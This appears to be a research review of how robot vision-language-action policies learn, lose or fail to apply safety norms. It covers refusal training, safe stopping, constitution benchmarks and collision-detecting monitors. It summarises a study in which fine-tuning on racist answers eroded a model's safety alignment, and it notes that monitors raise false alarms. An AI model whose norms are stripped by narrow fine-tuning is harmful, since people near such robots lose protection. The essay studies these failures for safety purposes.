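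Even the small difference between those figures is weak evidence of caution. Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the robot reached a point where harm was imminent, such as holding an object at the opening of a socket, even if it then fumbled. π0 reached that point in 61% of unsafe episodes, so it often failed only at the last step.

The pattern was similar on a real arm. Chen and colleagues used an unplugged power strip, an unlit cigarette and a soft mannequin as the baby, and ran 100 trials of each instruction. They tested π0 after training on safe examples alone and after training on an equal mixture of safe examples and refusals. The table shows how often π0 completed each task.

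| Task | Unsafe version, no refusals in training | Unsafe version, with refusals | Safe version, no refusals in training | Safe version, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby | 82% | 0% | 89% | 83% |
| Throw away valuables | 41% | 0% | 42% | 35% |
| Throw away a cigarette | 33% | 0% | 37% | 55% |
| Insert an object into an outlet | 25% | 1% | 33% | 33% |
| Mix cleaning products | 17% | 1% | 29% | 31% |
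| Average | 39.6% | 0.4% | 46.0% | 47.4% |

The refusal examples nearly eliminated unsafe completions without lowering average success on the safe tasks. A motion planner generated these examples too. In each one, the robot received an unsafe instruction, began a harmless part of the task, approached the relevant area and returned to its starting position before doing anything dangerous. By contrast, a person asked to give a baby a knife would probably refuse before moving.

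The refusals may still depend on surface patterns rather than an understanding of danger. In simulation, refusal training cut π0's unsafe success rate from 33% to 4%, and the remaining failures were mostly in safe and unsafe pairs that looked or sounded alike. The policy learned to refuse when the hazard had an obvious marker, such as an outlet or a stove. It was less reliable when the safe and unsafe scenes both included a baby and the same handover and differed only in the object's role.

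On the real arm, the policy never completed an unsafe handover after refusal training. But each task had only one unsafe instruction, so the policy could have learned to recognize that instruction or object. Hazards missing from the refusal examples would be a harder test.

Chen and colleagues don't say whether people or software produced the safe demonstrations for the real arm, so their results don't show whether the care people take carries over to a robot. The results do show that learning to perform a movement safely in one context doesn't teach a policy when not to perform it. Human demonstrations of only sensible tasks wouldn't teach it that either.

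### A prohibition does not say what to do instead

It is harder for a robot policy to stop a prohibited task once it is under way than to avoid starting it. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies trained not to perform a particular task by having them take over from an ordinary policy partway through it. Some policies that never turned on a prohibited stove when they controlled the robot from the start turned it on in every episode when they took over midway. Others left a prohibited task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

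A robot could obey the rule "Don't put the bottle on the rack" by dropping the bottle, which the person who wrote the rule would hardly want. To teach the robot a specific alternative, Liu and colleagues replaced each recorded movement in demonstrations of the prohibited task with a command to stay still and leave the gripper as it was. They also kept training the robot on demonstrations of permitted tasks.

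After takeover, the original policy completed the prohibited task in 99.7% of simulated episodes. A policy trained on refusals similar to those in HazardArena completed it in 11.6% and had a physical accident, such as a dropped object, in 4.1%. The policy trained to hold still completed it in 1.3% and had no recorded accidents. Without the demonstrations of permitted tasks, the robot stopped doing those tasks too.

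Liu and colleagues used this method only for tasks where they had first checked that holding still was safe. Holding still would be a poor response for a robot holding a knife beside a baby or tilting a kettle over a cup. A demonstration of someone setting the kettle upright and moving it away would be more useful than another written rule against pouring.

### Why text pretraining may not govern actions

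A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a model pretrained on a large amount of text, including text about why babies shouldn't have knives, so it is surprising that a VLA would hand a knife to a baby. The training objective partly explains this. Suppose one policy carries out every instruction, while another carries out every instruction except dangerous ones. If all the demonstrations are safe, both policies can fit them equally well, so behavior cloning does not favor the second.

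Robot training can also damage a model's knowledge, or at least its ability to express it. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with twelve benchmarks of questions about images, documents and charts. The model OpenVLA was built from scored above zero on all twelve, but after robot training, OpenVLA scored zero on ten of them. π0.5 also scored poorly on most, although its developers had mixed other kinds of data into its training to preserve such abilities.

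Hancock and colleagues reduced the loss by writing robot movements as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", and training only a small add-on to the model. The resulting policy, VLM2VLA, kept more than 85% of the original model's performance. It controlled only the gripper's position, not its rotation, so it could not learn to keep a mug level. It typically took about six seconds to produce each group of actions, which is too slow to react to a child's hand.

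One comparison used two versions of a policy with the same training. One wrote its movements in ordinary text, and the other wrote the digits of each movement with rarely used symbols. Both kept about the same amount of their language ability. When asked to pick up the item above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, the version that used ordinary text succeeded 60% of the time and the other 30%. With 30 trials each, these rates are imprecise, but they suggest that how actions are written affects whether a policy can apply the knowledge it has kept.

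Developers can also restore lost abilities after training. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) calculated how robot training had changed each layer of a model, split that change into components and learned how much of each component to keep. On a standard test of questions about images, the original model scored 53.8, π0.5, which was built from it, scored 8.2, and their merged model scored 48.7. The merged model's average success on three sets of LIBERO tasks was about 90%, compared with 91% for π0.5.

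One set of parameters can therefore support both language and movement. But these tests measure whether a model can describe a kitchen or answer a question about it, and a robot could do both perfectly and still hand someone a knife when it shouldn't.

A model can also lose its norms while keeping its abilities. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model on 1,500 examples, each pairing a photograph of a face with a racist answer to a question about it. They then asked the model about unrelated images and had another model rate the worst of three answers for harmfulness. The average rating rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100. When only 10% of the training examples were harmful, it was 39.1.

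This shows that good scores on image questions can't establish that a model kept its norms. It isn't evidence that robot training weakens norms, because ordinary robot demonstrations contain nothing like those answers.

Chen and colleagues suspect that robot training suppresses or bypasses safety knowledge the model still has. They point out that a vision-language model acting as a safety judge recognized every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their tests. But this judge was a separate model, so its answers don't show whether the policies retained that knowledge.

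A better test would compare a model's judgments with its own actions. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) does this for vision-language models that control a simulated robot through a small set of commands. It has each model judge whether a household instruction is risky and, separately, act on the same instruction with a prompt that doesn't mention safety. An agent that carries out an instruction it judged risky can identify the risk but doesn't act on that judgment.

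### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmarks

Developers can rely less on the policy's own knowledge if a separate model applies written rules while the robot operates. Google DeepMind calls a set of these rules a robot constitution. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presented a way to write constitutions and a benchmark called ASIMOV. In the benchmark, a model reads a description of a situation, sometimes with an image, and judges whether a given instruction is desirable. Researchers compare the model's answers with human judgments, both when the model has a constitution and when it doesn't.

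The paper also examines how specific the rules should be. "Never hand a knife to a baby" is easy to apply but doesn't cover broken glass. Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction, covers both but leaves much more to interpretation, such as whether lukewarm tea is harmful or how far a robot should go to stop a person from taking a risk.

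HazardArena's safety judge was prompted to assess whether the robot's next step could cause harm, but it flagged none of the property hazards, such as throwing away a ring. It apparently didn't classify losing a ring as harm. A more explicit prompt might fix this case, but developers would have to think of the case first.

Google DeepMind has since expanded the benchmark in *ASIMOV Benchmark v2* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues), which draws on accounts of real injuries and on the operating limits of robots. It tests, for example, whether models know that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. The questions test what a model understands, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a robot will act accordingly.

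The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing action. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced it in July 2026 together with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a task and passes each step to a VLA. The benchmark tests whether such a planner refuses unsafe steps, recognizes when a task is impossible and asks a person for help when uncertain.

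*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model outperformed its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear.

This arrangement works well for prohibitions, because the planner can reject "hand the knife to the baby" before the arm moves. It works less well for governing how the robot carries out a permitted action. Once the planner has approved "hand over the mug", the VLA still controls how fast the mug moves toward someone's face, and the planner can do little except stop it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* accordingly describes several layers of semantic, physical and operational safeguards, none of them perfect.

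### Recognizing when a rule applies

A robot can follow the rule "don't hit people" only if it can tell when it is about to hit someone. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested this ability with TouchSafeBench, a set of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot follows a person around a home or moves objects in the same space. Models received images from three moments and had to classify the robot as safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In a second task, they had to predict a collision up to about a second ahead.

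Wang and colleagues scored the answers with Macro-F1. For each of the three categories, F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the model's answers in that category that were correct, with recall $R$, the share of true cases it found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 averages F1 over the three categories, so a model can't score well by always answering "safe". The table shows each model's best score, out of 100, across the image types it received. The human expert judged a subset of the same clips, using ordinary color images from all four cameras.

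| Judge | Current contact | Imminent collision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 49.6 | 44.2 |
| Human expert | 74.1 | 75.3 |

The expert was much better than the models but far from perfect, partly because light contact left no visible trace and no camera showed the robot's whole body. Both had particular trouble detecting contact with furniture and walls.

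The models also raised many false alarms. With color images from all four cameras, GPT-5.5 predicted a collision in 74% of near misses, in which the robot came close to a person without touching anyone, compared with 22% for the expert. Gemini Robotics-ER's rate was 34%, but it was no better at recognizing collisions overall. A robot that stopped at every false alarm would be frustrating to work beside, and its owner might turn the monitor off.

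A test on real recordings helps explain the errors. GPT-5.5 classified whether a mobile robot was within a meter of a person and was right 52% of the time, about as often as guessing. Its answers matched its own estimates of distance and movement in 49 of 50 clips, but those estimates correlated poorly with the measured values (0.24). The model applied the rule consistently to the wrong distances, so a clearer rule would not have fixed the errors.

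These models predate Gemini Robotics ER 2, and the benchmark tests judgments about short clips rather than a robot's reactions. A robot could also enforce a minimum distance with dedicated sensors instead of a vision-language model. Wang and colleagues recommend giving monitors explicit information about the robot's shape and position.

### Whether behavior carries only habits

A written sentence can state a norm explicitly with the word "must", which a recording of behavior can't do. But stating a norm doesn't ensure that a robot follows it. In ManiGuard, the same kind of written safety clause made policies safer at closing a jar but often less safe at removing an object from a pile. Text can also carry bad habits, as did the racist answers that Gulati and Raval used for training.

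Demonstrated behavior can teach a prohibition. In HazardArena, the policy learned to refuse from recorded movements, without a written explanation of why the act was wrong. However, the movements made sense only when paired with text. An arm that approaches a table and backs away conveys little on its own, but it shows a refusal if the instruction was "put the fork in the outlet".

Observers learn different things from the same recording depending on what they already know. Suppose a toddler runs up to a waiter carrying soup, and the waiter stops, lifts the tray and waits for the child to pass. An adult watching would infer that people should keep hot food away from small children, and would expect the same care with a pot of tea but not with a tray of napkins. A policy trained only on the movements might learn to raise a tray whenever something small approaches.

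The adult can infer the norm because they already know that soup burns and that people ought to protect children. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that inferring what people want requires assumptions that can't come from observation alone. A VLA could get such assumptions from pretraining on text, if they remain after robot training and affect the robot's actions.

People's reactions to mistakes can be better evidence of a norm than smooth, successful work. Someone who brushes a stranger's sleeve and quickly pulls back, looking apologetic, treats the contact as a mistake even though it did no harm. A colleague who reaches out to stop someone else's careless movement also treats it as a mistake. Developers who remove failures and interruptions from their datasets may therefore remove some of the clearest evidence of what people consider unacceptable.

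Researchers could compare text and behavior by training four versions of one policy on the same safe demonstrations. One version would also get written rules, another refusal examples, a third both, and the fourth neither. If the rules and refusal examples covered handing a knife to a baby, the test could use scissors and a soft toy shaped like a knife. A policy that had learned the norm would hand over the toy but not the scissors, while one that had learned only what knives look like would do the opposite.
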